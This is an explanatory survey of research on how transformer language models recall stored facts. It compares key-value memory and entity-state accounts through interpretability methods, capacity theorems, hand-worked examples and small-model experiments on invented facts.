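# Key-value memory and entity state as two accounts of how language models recall facts

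## How a language model recalls a fact, and two ways to interpret it

Factual recall is a language model's ability to supply a fact that its prompt does not contain. Given the words "Paris is in the country of", a model trained on enough text continues with "France". The prompt doesn't mention France, so the answer has to come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers usually write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as (Paris, is in the country of, France).

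There are two common accounts of how the weights produce the attribute. In the key-value account, parts of the network called MLP layers work as a lookup table, which returns a stored value when the input matches a stored key. In the entity-state account, the network first builds a representation of Paris that holds many of the city's attributes, and later computations extract the one relevant to the sentence. The difference matters for correcting a single false fact inside a model, and for an older dispute over whether a system that learns only from text represents the things the text is about.

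### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which consist of a few dozen layers of the same design, one on top of the other. Before the first layer, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Suppose that it cuts the example into six: "Paris", "is", "in", "the", "country", "of". A table of embeddings then supplies a vector for each token, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and every layer adds two further vectors to it:

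vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is called the residual stream. Each layer adds to the sum rather than replacing it, so an early layer's contribution stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

Attention carries information from one token to another, which the MLP layer cannot do. Each layer has a number of attention heads. A head gives a weight to the current token and to every earlier one, passes their vectors through a matrix of its own, and adds the weighted sum to the residual stream of the current token. A head at "of" can in this way fetch something from "Paris". The reverse cannot happen, since attention in these models runs only backwards. The vector at "Paris" is therefore the same whether the sentence goes on to ask for the country, the river or the mayor, and whatever the network computes there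 it computes before any relation has come up. (In a prompt such as "The country that contains Paris is", where the relation comes first, this restriction falls away.)

The MLP layer processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, one for each neuron in the layer. It then sets the negative numbers to zero or close to it, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final token, "of", into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If recall has worked, "France" has the highest probability.

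Researchers mainly use two methods to study this process. The first is a linear probe, a linear map trained to predict some property from the model's internal vectors. To test whether the vector at "Paris" contains the country, a researcher collects the vectors for several hundred cities, fits the map on most of them and checks it on the rest. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a simple form, but not that the model uses it. Testing that requires the second method, which is to interfere with the computation.

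An interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching, replaces part of the model's internal state on one prompt with the corresponding part from another. For example, researchers can run the model on "Tokyo is in the country of", save the vector at "Tokyo" after the tenth layer, and write it over the vector at "Paris" in the original prompt. If the model now answers "Japan", the vector carries the information that later layers use to tell the two cities apart. Repeating the swap at different layers and tokens also shows at which layer a piece of information reaches a given token.

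### The outline of recall

In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) write that a "canonical picture" of recall has emerged. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) summarise it in much the same terms in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*.

The model begins by combining the tokens of the name. "Paris" is a single token and needs little combining, but many names span several tokens. For example, the model cannot connect "Space" with facts about Seattle until it has processed "Needle". *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) suggests that this may be why knowledge of an entity gathers at the last token of its name. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied the same operation on English words that the tokenizer had split. Within one early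 layer of Llama2-7B, attention passes a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the MLP merges it with the last piece's embedding. Other models take up to ten layers, depending on how they encode token order.

In the next step, enrichment, the early and middle layers add attributes to the entity representation, which is the vector at the last token of the name. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces this step mainly to the early MLP layers. Meanwhile, information about the relation moves to the final token of the prompt, where attention heads then extract the matching attribute from the entity representation.

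Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, used interchange interventions to time these events in four open models of 28 to 36 layers. Agarwal copied the final-token vector from a prompt about the language of France into a prompt about the capital of France. If the model then answered "French", the vector already determined which relation the model used. Agarwal tested for the entity in the same way, with a vector from a prompt about the capital of Japan, and checked whether the model answered "Tokyo". The final-token vector determined the relation 10 to 16 layers before it determined the entity. Yet information about the entity was present from the start at the entity's own token. In the early and middle layers, a swap there changed the answer in 90 to 100 percent of cases, compared with about 2 percent for a swap at the final token. In the late layers, the pattern reversed. The set of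 prompts was small, and many asked for plurals or past tenses rather than facts about the world, but the order was the same in all four models.

This outline is incomplete. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes recall as several mechanisms whose contributions add up, and Hochman and colleagues find that for most facts, at least one alternative set of layers is enough to retrieve them. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen models, factual associations lie more in attention than in the MLP layers. Some facts also depend on more than the subject and relation. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) gave models prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" and found that the year influences the answer in two ways. It alters the vector at the end of the player's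 name, and the final token also attends to it directly. Words before a name can therefore shape the entity's representation, so the model does not retrieve it as a fixed whole.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

The key-value account comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They start by rearranging the formula of the MLP layer. Without its constant terms, it reads

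MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the layer's input vector for the token. Each neuron i has a key kᵢ, which is a row of the first matrix, and a value vᵢ, which is a row of the second. The dot product x · kᵢ measures how well the input matches the key. In the simplest case, the function f changes negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The layer then weights each value by the result and adds them up. In practice, many keys respond at once, unlike in an ordinary lookup table, where each key responds to a single input.

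The formula holds for any MLP of this type, even one with random weights, so it is not by itself evidence that the layer stores anything. Beckmann (2026) similarly points out in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* that any matrix multiplication can be read as combining inputs into a pattern or as retrieving stored rows, since the arithmetic is identical. Researchers still had to test whether the keys match anything recognisable and whether the values fit the keys.

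Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on a large collection of Wikipedia articles. Each layer has 4,096 neurons, and they picked ten at random from each layer, 160 in all. For each neuron's key, they found the 25 prefixes in the training set (beginnings of sentences, cut off at some word) that matched it best. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 and marked each one as shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a common topic. They found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average, and these patterns covered 65 to 80 percent of the prefixes. For example, one key in the first layer responds to text that ends in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responds to text about television shows. Shallow patterns dominate in layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns dominate in layers 10 to 16.

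"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" reports weaker results for the values. It converts each value into a ranking of the vocabulary and compares the top token with the word that followed the key's best-matching prefix. In the lower ten layers the two almost never agreed, possibly because those layers do not yet write in the format of the output vocabulary. From layer 11 on, agreement rose to 3.5 percent, which is far above chance (0.0004 percent), but the two still disagreed for the great majority of neurons. A single key-value pair also does not usually determine what a layer contributes. A typical input activates between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top prediction differs from that of every one of its values.

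These tests covered phrases and topics but no facts, so they did not check for a key that responds to Paris together with "country of" and has a value that favours France. The later editing method ROME, which Kowshik and Feucht (2024) explain for students in *Factual Association*, applies the idea to facts by treating the subject as a key and writing the new fact into its value. Researchers still interpret MLP layers as memories more generally, for instance in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

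The entity-state account goes back to Li, Nye and Andreas (2021). *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* argued that a model's vectors for the entities in a text encode each entity's current properties, and that a linear probe can recover this information and an experimenter can alter it with predictable effects. The paper studied situations set up by the text, such as someone taking a key out of a chest, and left background knowledge aside. Using the account to explain how a model recalls which country Paris is in therefore extends the original idea.

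### Three hypotheses

The two accounts are less opposed than they look, partly because "lookup" can mean two different things. It helps to keep three hypotheses apart.

Hypothesis A is that the model stores a separate entry for each subject-relation pair. One entry maps Paris and "country" to France, and another maps Paris and "river" to the Seine. These entries are no more related to each other than to an entry about Tokyo. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) contains a construction of this kind, in which an MLP layer receives the sum of a subject vector and a relation vector and selects the attribute. The number of neurons grows as the number of subjects times the number of attributes. This kind of lookup needs the subject and relation at the same token position. In "Paris is in the country of", the relation comes after the subject, so the two can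 be combined only after "Paris". Under A, the vector at "Paris" therefore has to do little more than identify the city.

Hypothesis B is that the model has one state for each entity and many readers that use it, a reader being any later computation that extracts one attribute or one kind of attribute. The technical term for such multiple use of a single internal variable is fan-out. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, give the idea an exact form, in which the vector for a subject is a sum of vectors for its attributes. Roughly:

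e(Paris) = u(country: France) + u(language: French) + u(river: Seine) + …

A small MLP then uses the relation to select the matching term and block the others. The MLP contains no facts, because they are all in the embeddings. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) calls storage in the arrangement of embeddings "geometric memory". It contrasts this with associative memory, where the embeddings can be arbitrary because a separate matrix holds the associations.

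In Hypothesis C, a lookup keyed on the entity alone returns the entity's state. At the last token of the name, neurons whose keys match Paris add values that contain France, French and the Seine together, and the relation selects among them later. In an idealised case described by Beckmann, an MLP layer at "Jordan" first merges the first name and surname into a single feature for Michael Jordan, which then brings in several others, including basketball and the Chicago Bulls. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) write in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* that lookup and geometric storage "need not compete" in pretrained models, because a lookup over the early and middle layers can produce the enriched vector that the geometric picture then describes.

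If C holds, "lookup" and "state" describe different parts of one process, so there is no need to choose between them. Lookup is how the vector at "Paris" gets its contents, and state is what those contents are and how later layers use them. Much of the evidence cited in the dispute therefore cannot settle it. For example, C is consistent with a neuron that responds to "Paris" and adds the country, and also with a probe that finds the country in the vector at "Paris". To distinguish A from B and C, researchers need to test whether the attributes are in the entity representation before the relation arrives, and whether different relations draw on the same vector. To distinguish B from C, they need to test whether the facts are in the embeddings or in the MLP weights. A model may also handle some facts one way and some another.

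All three hypotheses allow an entity's attributes to contradict each other. The sum for Paris above, for example, would work just as well if its terms for country and language did. A coherent entity state is a stronger hypothesis, in which the attributes constrain one another. Changing the country from France to Italy would then change the language to Italian but leave the currency as the euro. This could happen because the attribute vectors overlap or because later layers infer one attribute from another. Since a coherent state is a special case of the state in B or C, it shares most of their predictions, and the predictions differ mainly when someone changes an attribute.

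### What each hypothesis predicts

Six kinds of test bear on the choice between the two interpretations, and some need explaining. Capacity concerns which part of the network has to grow as the number of facts increases, not how large the whole network must be. Ravfogel and colleagues note that their construction needs about as many parameters in total as a lookup does, but keeps them in the embeddings. In the transfer test, a researcher freezes the part of the network that answers queries and supplies new entities with new facts. Suppressing a neuron means setting its activation to zero. This test is informative only when it has an effect, because an entry may be spread over many neurons. A swap replaces one attribute in the entity representation while the model runs. An edit changes the weights permanently.

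The table takes each hypothesis in its pure form.

| Test | A: one entry per subject-relation pair | B: one state per entity, many readers | C: lookup by entity, which returns the state | Coherent entity state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | MLP neurons grow with subjects times relations | Entity vectors need room for every relation; the MLP stays small | Lookup entries grow with the number of entities; vectors need room as in B | As B or C, with savings where one attribute implies another |
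| Transfer to new facts | Fails, since each new pair needs its own entry | Succeeds once the new entity has a vector | The old readers work on the new state, but the lookup needs a new entry to produce it | As B or C; some facts that nobody taught the model follow from those it learned |
| Suppressing one neuron | One fact goes and the entity's other facts stay | One relation suffers across many entities, if the neuron belongs to a reader | Several facts about one entity weaken together, if the neuron belongs to the lookup | Nothing beyond B or C |
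| Linear readout at the name's last token, before the relation | Little beyond what the name itself gives away | Many attributes, as soon as the model has combined the name's tokens | Many attributes, but only after the lookup layers | As B or C; the attributes agree with one another even where the model is wrong |
| Swapping one attribute (the country of Paris becomes Japan) | No effect, as the vector has no such part | Answers about the country change; the language stays French | As B, if the swap comes after the lookup | The language becomes Japanese and the currency the yen |
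| Editing one fact (Paris is now in Italy) | Only that answer changes | Every computation that reads the country gives Italy; other attributes stay | As B, though a rough edit can damage other facts in the same entry | Ripple effects: the language becomes Italian as well |

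## Theory: what each kind of storage requires

A lookup table and an entity state have different requirements for network size. Researchers have worked out these requirements for small, idealised networks by building weights that store a given set of facts and proving how few weights are enough.

### A matrix as a memory

The mathematical form of a key-value memory is an associative memory, which Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson described in 1972. Take F pairs of vectors, each consisting of a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ with d numbers apiece. For each pair, multiply every number in the value by every number in the key. The result is a d × d matrix, the outer product vᵢkᵢᵀ, and the memory is the sum of all these matrices:

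W = Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ

Multiplying W by a query vector q gives

W q = Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ · q)

This is the formula for an MLP layer without the function f, so the weight of each value is the dot product of its key with the query. If the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the query kⱼ gives weight 1 to vⱼ and weight 0 to every other value, so retrieval is perfect. However, a space of d dimensions has room for only d such keys, although the matrix contains d² numbers.

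The memory can hold far more keys if they only need to be nearly at right angles, which is easy to arrange with random vectors. According to *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), suitably scaled random vectors in d dimensions have a length of about 1, and the dot product of any two is of order 1/√d, or about 0.03 when d is 1,000.

Retrieval doesn't have to be exact either. A language model scores each token by the dot product of its vector with the output, so a fact survives as long as the right value scores highest. When the query is kᵢ, the score of the value vⱼ is

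vⱼ · W kᵢ = Σₜ (vⱼ · vₜ)(kₜ · kᵢ)

For the right value, the term with t = i contributes 1. Almost all other terms are products of two small overlaps, so each is of order 1/d. Their signs are random, so they largely cancel, leaving a total error of about √F/d. With d = 1,000 and 10,000 stored pairs, the typical error is 0.1, and the largest error among the 10,000 candidates is about 0.4, well below the right value's score of about 1. With 100,000 pairs, the largest error is about 1.4, and retrieval fails for most keys.

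This interference, known as cross-talk, gets much worse when keys resemble each other. Suppose the key for Geneva has a dot product of 0.6 with the keys for Lyon and Marseille, perhaps because people speak French in all three cities. Suppose also that the vectors for different countries are at right angles. A query for Geneva's country then returns 1 × Switzerland + 0.6 × France + 0.6 × France, which is 1 × Switzerland + 1.2 × France, and the model answers "France". An associative memory therefore works best when the keys of related entities are no more similar than those of unrelated ones.

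### How many pairs fit

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that the sum of outer products almost certainly retrieves every pair once d² exceeds F times some power of log F. The number of facts a matrix can store is thus roughly proportional to its number of weights.

Two groups have since found the exact limit for the best possible matrix. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, derived it with methods from statistical physics, and Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved it. For large d, some matrix stores all F pairs if d² is greater than 2F log F, and none does if d² is smaller. With d = 1,000, the limit is about 46,000 pairs. The plain sum stores fewer pairs because its correct scores vary widely,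 whereas the best matrix raises each correct score just above the highest incorrect one.

Nichani and colleagues assume here that every key has its own value. If keys share values, the capacity can be as low as d, which is a serious restriction for facts such as which country a city is in, since many cities share a country. An MLP is less restricted. Its number of weights must still be roughly proportional to F, but beyond that it needs only as many neurons as there are facts with the same answer. In Nichani and colleagues' construction, the first matrix is random and the second depends on the facts. The MLP then weights each value by a power of the dot product, which suppresses cross-talk. For example, squaring shrinks an overlap of 0.1 to 0.01, while a key's match with itself stays at 1.

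They then put these memories into a one-layer transformer that reads a subject and a relation scattered among irrelevant tokens. With N subjects and R relations, there are N × R facts. In one construction, attention adds the subject's vector to the relation's vector, and the MLP uses this sum as the key for the answer. This is Hypothesis A, with one entry per subject-relation pair, and the MLP needs about N × R weights, ignoring logarithmic factors.

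Another construction has no MLP. Attention maps Paris to the sum of all its attributes (France + French + Seine) and maps "country" to the sum of all countries. France occurs in both sums and scores 2, while French and Japan each score 1. The map from Paris to its attributes looks up a state by entity, as in Hypothesis C, but is stored in the attention weights. The construction works only if different relations have separate sets of answers, which the paper assumes. Otherwise, for someone born in London who died in Paris, both cities would score 2 when the question is about birthplace.

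No memory can improve much on these results. Storing F facts with M possible answers each takes at least F log M bits, because fewer bits could not distinguish all the possible sets of facts. Nichani and colleagues count only the bits in the memory's own weights. They treat the embeddings as fixed, reasoning that the whole network uses them, so they cannot be rearranged to suit a single memory. If training can adapt the embeddings to the facts, the embeddings can store some of those bits.

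### MLPs that store facts efficiently

For MLPs, the number of weights that Nichani and colleagues prove sufficient exceeds the theoretical minimum by a factor of (log F)¹¹, which, taken at face value, is in the billions for tens of thousands of facts. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) removes this factor by splitting the MLP into an encoder and a decoder. An MLP that produces the full value vector for each key needs about d × F weights. The encoder instead produces a short code, which a linear decoder expands into the value vector. About log M numbers are enough for the code, because a random projection to that few dimensions still preserves which value scores highest. Each number in the code takes one or two weights per fact, so the total is of order F log M, which matches the minimum.

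This holds when the value vectors are easy to tell apart. Two value vectors might point the same way, with one twice as long as the other. If the MLP returns the shorter one, the longer one scores higher against it, and the model produces the wrong token. To produce the right token, the MLP has to return a vector that points in the opposite direction. Dugan and colleagues define decodability, a measure of how easily the value vectors can be told apart, and the number of weights needed grows with the inverse square of decodability.

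Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, found a simpler recipe. (A Hebbian memory is another name for the sum of outer products, after the psychologist Donald Hebb.) Their MLP is

MLP(x) = B(Ax ⊙ Gx)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. A and G are random, and B is a sum of outer products between the values and the transformed keys Akᵢ ⊙ Gkᵢ. On average, this weights each value by the square of the dot product between its key and the query. With m neurons, the right value leads every competitor by at least

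1 − C √(F log F / (m d))

for some constant C. The lead is positive as long as m × d, and so the number of weights, is of order F log F. If keys or values cluster together, the MLP needs more weights. It also needs more if the keys that a query activates by mistake belong to the values most easily confused with the right one.

Inside a transformer, the correct answer has to outscore the others by more than a tiny margin, because attention gives the MLP only an approximate key. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues put the tolerable error in that key at about √(d/(F log F)) for an MLP that stores F facts, so the more facts it stores, the more precise the key has to be.

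These constructions change what Hypothesis A predicts about individual neurons. Since A and G are random, every neuron contributes to every fact. Garcia and colleagues point out that keeping facts in separate neurons would waste capacity. An MLP can therefore be a pure lookup table without having a neuron for any particular fact. Suppressing one neuron would slightly weaken many unrelated facts instead of removing one.

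The title "MLPs are Hebbians" refers to a more general theorem, which states that an MLP exactly equals a Hebbian memory of its own inputs and outputs after a correction for correlations between its neurons. The theorem requires only that this correction exists, so it holds even for an MLP that selects attributes from a state, as does the key-value formula of Geva and colleagues.

### Putting the facts into the embeddings

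Ravfogel and colleagues make the embeddings adjustable. In their setup, each of R relations matches N subjects one-to-one with the same N attributes, so an attribute can be the answer to several relations. Their Theorem 4.1 states that a one-layer transformer can recall all N × R facts with 6R log₂N + 1 numbers per embedding and an MLP with width of order R log N. They prove this by constructing such a network.

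First, each attribute receives a code of 6 log₂N numbers, each +1 or −1. A code's dot product with itself is 6 log₂N. If the codes are chosen at random, then with positive probability no two different codes have a dot product above 4.5 log₂N. So there must be a set of codes in which each code has a larger dot product with itself than with any other.

The embedding of a subject consists of the codes of its R attributes in order, followed by a zero. If country, language and river are relations 1, 2 and 3, the embedding of Paris starts with the codes for France, French and Seine. The embedding of relation j is all zeros except for j in the last place. Attention adds the two embeddings, so the MLP receives all R codes and j.

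The MLP has to keep block j and erase the rest. For each block ℓ it computes a gate value

g = 2|j − ℓ|

which is 0 for the right block and at least 2 for any other. It then replaces each number z in the block with

ReLU(z − g) − ReLU(−z − g)

where ReLU changes negative numbers to zero. If g is 0, the result is z. If g is 2 or more, both expressions in brackets are negative, since z is either +1 or −1, and the result is 0. Adding up the blocks leaves the code of the right attribute, which the model then matches against its vocabulary.

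This is a special case of Hypothesis B, in which each attribute vector is zero outside its own block.

In a second version of the proof, attention heads replace the MLP as readers, and each relation has a head that copies its block from the subject. A third version uses two heads per layer and discards half of the remaining blocks at each layer, so it needs about log₂R layers. Both are closer than the MLP version to the general pattern of recall in pretrained models, where attention heads extract the attribute.

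The result depends heavily on relations sharing their attributes. If every subject-relation pair has an answer that occurs nowhere else, 6 log₂(NR) numbers per embedding are enough. The embedding of France can then be an identifier for Paris combined with an identifier for "country", so adding the embeddings of Paris and "country" produces it directly. Here, the embedding of Paris only identifies the city, and the facts are in the embeddings of the answers. Learned embeddings therefore don't necessarily produce an entity state.

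### Twelve facts by hand

Four cities and three relations are enough to show both kinds of storage at work:

| City | 1. Country | 2. Language | 3. River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | France | French | Seine |
| Vienna | Austria | German | Danube |
| Berlin | Germany | German | Spree |
| Budapest | Hungary | Hungarian | Danube |

In the lookup, each city and each relation has a vector of length 1, and these vectors are all at right angles to each other. The MLP has twelve neurons, one for each fact. The key of the neuron for Vienna's language is the sum of the vectors for Vienna and "language", and the neuron's activation is ReLU(x · k − 1), where x is the input and k is the key. When the input is Vienna + language, the dot product is 2 and the activation is 1. The neurons for Vienna's river and Berlin's language match only half of the input, so each has a dot product of 1 and an activation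 of 0. The other neurons are inactive too, and the layer returns German.

For the state, two numbers are enough to distinguish up to four answers per relation. In each column, the first answer from the top gets the code (1, 1), the next new one (1, −1), then (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each attribute vector has six places, with its code in the two that belong to its relation and zeros elsewhere. Adding up the three attribute vectors of each city gives

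Paris = (1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1)

Vienna = (1, −1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1)

Berlin = (−1, 1 | 1, −1 | −1, 1)

Budapest = (−1, −1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1)

Vienna and Berlin share a middle block because they have the same language, and Vienna and Budapest share a last block because they are on the same river. To find Vienna's language, the MLP computes the gate values for relation 2, which are 2, 0 and 2. The outer blocks become zero and the middle one passes through, leaving (0, 0 | 1, −1 | 0, 0). This vector has a dot product of 2 with German, 0 with French, −2 with Hungarian and 0 with every country and river, so the answer is German.

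To add Munich (Germany, German, Isar), the lookup needs three new neurons, while the state version needs one new row, (−1, 1 | 1, −1 | −1, −1), and no change to its MLP. Adding the mayor as a fourth relation then requires a new neuron for every city in the lookup, while the state version needs a new block in every row and one new gate.

The same count for 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, with the longer codes of Theorem 4.1, looks like this:

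| | 4 cities, 3 relations | 4,096 subjects, 16 relations |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 12 | 65,536 |
| Neurons in the lookup | 12 | 65,536 |
| Gates in the state version | 3 | 16 |
| Neurons in its widest layer | 18 | 2,336 |
| Code numbers per subject | 6 | 1,152 |
| Code numbers for all subjects | 24 | 4,718,592 |

The widest layer of the state version has two neurons for each code number and two for each gate. In the small example it is wider than the lookup, but with 4,096 subjects the lookup is 28 times as wide. Doubling the number of subjects from there would add 65,536 neurons to the lookup and only 192 to this layer.

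Lookup can be more efficient than one neuron per fact. If every pair had its own random key and its own answer, a single matrix with about 1.45 million weights could store 65,536 pairs, by the limit Barnfield and colleagues proved. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* describes a much less efficient form of lookup. It keeps all embeddings at right angles to each other and builds an MLP that can supply any missing part of a fact from the other two. This takes three neurons for every combination of subject and answer, or about 50 million here.

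### Questions that take several steps

Answering a question such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" requires two facts, and the second is about a person the question doesn't name. The state of x contains the name of x's wife but not her attributes. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this creates a trade-off for a model that must answer such questions immediately.

Their Theorem 4.2 gives a lower bound on the number of bits in the attention and MLP weights when each embedding has D bits. The bound comes from two counts. First, there are (N!)ᴿ ways to choose R one-to-one relations on N subjects, and the answers to all k-step questions narrow this choice to at most N! rearrangements. The weights and embeddings together must therefore have enough bits to distinguish (N!)ᴿ⁻¹ cases. Second, each step can follow any of R relations, so there are Rᵏ k-step questions about one subject. If the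 subject's embedding is too small to hold all the answers, the weights must supply the rest.

Theorem 4.3 describes two k-layer networks that meet this requirement in different ways. The first has small embeddings and an MLP whose width is of order N × R, and each layer looks up one step. Every layer needs its own copy of the table, unless the layers share weights. The second stores the answers to all k-step questions in the subject's embedding, and each layer discards the branches that don't match the next relation. The embedding's size therefore grows in proportion to Rᵏ log N. With 16 relations, each subject has 256 answers for two steps and 4,096 for three.

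Writing out the intermediate steps avoids both problems. Once the model has produced the name of x's wife as a token, that token's embedding contains her attributes, which the model can use in the next step. By Theorem 4.4, one layer is then enough for any number of steps, with embeddings of order R log N + k and an MLP of order R log N.

The lower bound is weak for small sets of facts. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the first count gives no lower bound on the number of weights once each embedding has about 160 bits. The second count starts to apply to two-step questions only at about 131,000 subjects. Ravfogel and colleagues also leave open how many weights a model needs when its embeddings are of intermediate size.

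### Where the facts have gone

The state construction makes the MLP smaller, but its total storage is of the same order as a lookup's. N embeddings, each of size on the order of R log N, contain on the order of N × R × log N numbers, which is also what the MLP of Dugan and colleagues would need for the same facts. In the example with 4,096 subjects, it takes 12 bits to pick out one attribute, so all the facts together contain at most 786,432 bits. The codes use exactly six times as many bits. The selector has only about 14,000 nonzero entries, but its full matrices have about 8 million entries.

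Using facts stored in an MLP takes more computation than using facts stored in embeddings. An MLP multiplies its input by all of its keys at every token, while reading an embedding requires fetching one row from a table. Ravfogel and colleagues mention this difference as a reason for recent designs that give every layer its own embedding table.

A larger problem in applying the theorem to real models is that it gives each subject its own embedding, which most names don't have. The Space Needle, for example, has no row of its own in the embedding table. The rows for "Space" and "Needle" are also used for every other phrase containing those words, so they can't hold the tower's city and architect. Ravfogel and colleagues accept that, for such names, the structure may emerge only in later layers.

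Some part of the network then has to turn a combination of tokens into the right state. If the facts are arbitrary, so is the relationship between names and states, and the network has to store it as a lookup with one entry per entity, as in Hypothesis C. This saves little storage. The encoder of Dugan and colleagues needs at least one weight per key for each number it produces, so N states, each with on the order of R log N numbers, again require about N × R × log N weights. The facts have moved from the embeddings back into the MLP or attention weights. For long names, capacity alone therefore can't distinguish Hypothesis A from Hypothesis C, because both need storage in proportion to the number of facts.

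### Attributes of one entity and relations between entities

Noroozizadeh and colleagues also contrast associative with geometric memory, but their geometric memory is not quite an entity state. They describe facts as a graph, in which each entity is a node and each pair that occurs together in training is an edge. Let f(u)[v] be the score that the model gives to v after the input u. A model has memorised the graph associatively if this score is high only when an edge connects u and v. In the simplest case,

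f(u)[v] = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), with W = Σ Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ over all edges

where Φ(u) is the embedding of u. The embeddings are arbitrary and reveal nothing about the edges. A model has memorised the graph geometrically if, for any two nodes, the score reflects how close they are in the graph, even over several steps. In the simplest case,

f(u)[v] = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

Here there is no matrix W, so the arrangement of the embeddings has to encode the edges. A broader definition also includes models in which only a probe can extract the multi-step closeness. The geometry may be in any layer.

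For example, suppose training includes the pairs Paris–France, France–Europe, Tokyo–Japan and Japan–Asia. A geometric memory could place Paris, France and Europe on a unit circle at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, and Tokyo, Japan and Asia at 180, 210 and 240 degrees. The dot product of Paris and Europe is then 0.5, and that of Paris and Asia is −0.5, although neither pair occurred in training. In an associative memory with random embeddings, both scores would be close to zero. The associative memory stores the training pairs more precisely, but it contains no information about other pairs.

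This kind of geometry stores information in the positions of entities relative to each other, and all edges are of the same kind. The construction of Ravfogel and colleagues instead stores it within each entity's vector, which has a separate part for each relation. Its embedding of Paris contains a random code for France that carries no information about Europe.

This also explains why the geometric memory of Noroozizadeh and colleagues can help with multi-step questions, even though Ravfogel and colleagues prove that answering such questions takes substantial resources. The proof concerns exact answers for arbitrary relations. Noroozizadeh and colleagues study graphs with a simple shape, such as several long paths that start from one node, where knowing which nodes are close together is enough to find the right path.

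The two kinds of geometry also have different implications for a coherent entity state. Ravfogel and colleagues use independent blocks in their construction. They assume that facts are random, so one attribute carries no information about another and a network would gain nothing by connecting them. They expect an ideal embedding of real facts to reflect the correlations between those facts, but their theorems don't cover that case. When an entity's position instead depends on its neighbours, changing one fact can disturb others, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest could make single facts harder to edit or remove.

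## Experiments on models trained with invented facts

Researchers can build both kinds of storage by hand, but a model trained on examples may learn either one or a mixture. To find out which, they train small models on invented facts.

Invented facts allow cleaner tests because real facts follow patterns. A model that has never read about Haruto Takahashi can still predict that he speaks Japanese, and a linear probe can make the same prediction from his name. If the experimenter pairs subjects with attributes at random, no fact predicts another. A correct answer must then come from storage, and a probe that works on subjects outside its training data must have found the attribute itself. The experimenter also knows exactly how many facts there are and can replace all of them at once.

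### Random facts in a one-layer model

Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on facts about 4,096 subjects. Each model learned between 2 and 16 relations, and each relation randomly paired the subjects one-to-one with the same 4,096 attributes. Each training example had three tokens (subject, relation, attribute), and the model learned to predict the attribute from the subject and relation. Attention had fixed, equal weights, so it only combined the subject's vector with the relation's. The MLP's hidden layer was four times as wide as the embedding. Accuracy was the share of all facts that the model recalled. There were no held-out facts, because a random fact can't be inferred from the others.

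In the main experiment, training adjusts all the model's parameters, including the embeddings. In a control, the subjects' embeddings stay fixed at their random starting values, which is the setting that Nichani and colleagues analysed. The model then has to store the facts in the attention and MLP weights or in the output vectors, which training still adjusts.

With 16 relations (65,536 facts), the models with learned embeddings recalled every fact once the embeddings had 128 dimensions, while the control needed at least 512. These thresholds are rough because each step in this range doubled the dimension. The models with learned embeddings recalled 99 percent of the facts at 64 dimensions, while the control recalled only 55 percent at 256. An MLP of this design has about 8d² weights for dimension d, so recalling every fact took about 131,000 MLP weights with learned embeddings and about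 2.1 million in the control.

At 64 dimensions, the MLP has about 33,000 weights, one for every two facts. To hold all the facts by itself, it would have to store more than 20 bits per weight. Ravfogel and colleagues cite a scaling law by Allen-Zhu and Li under which trained language models store about 2 bits per parameter. This suggests that most of the information is in the input embeddings or the output vectors.

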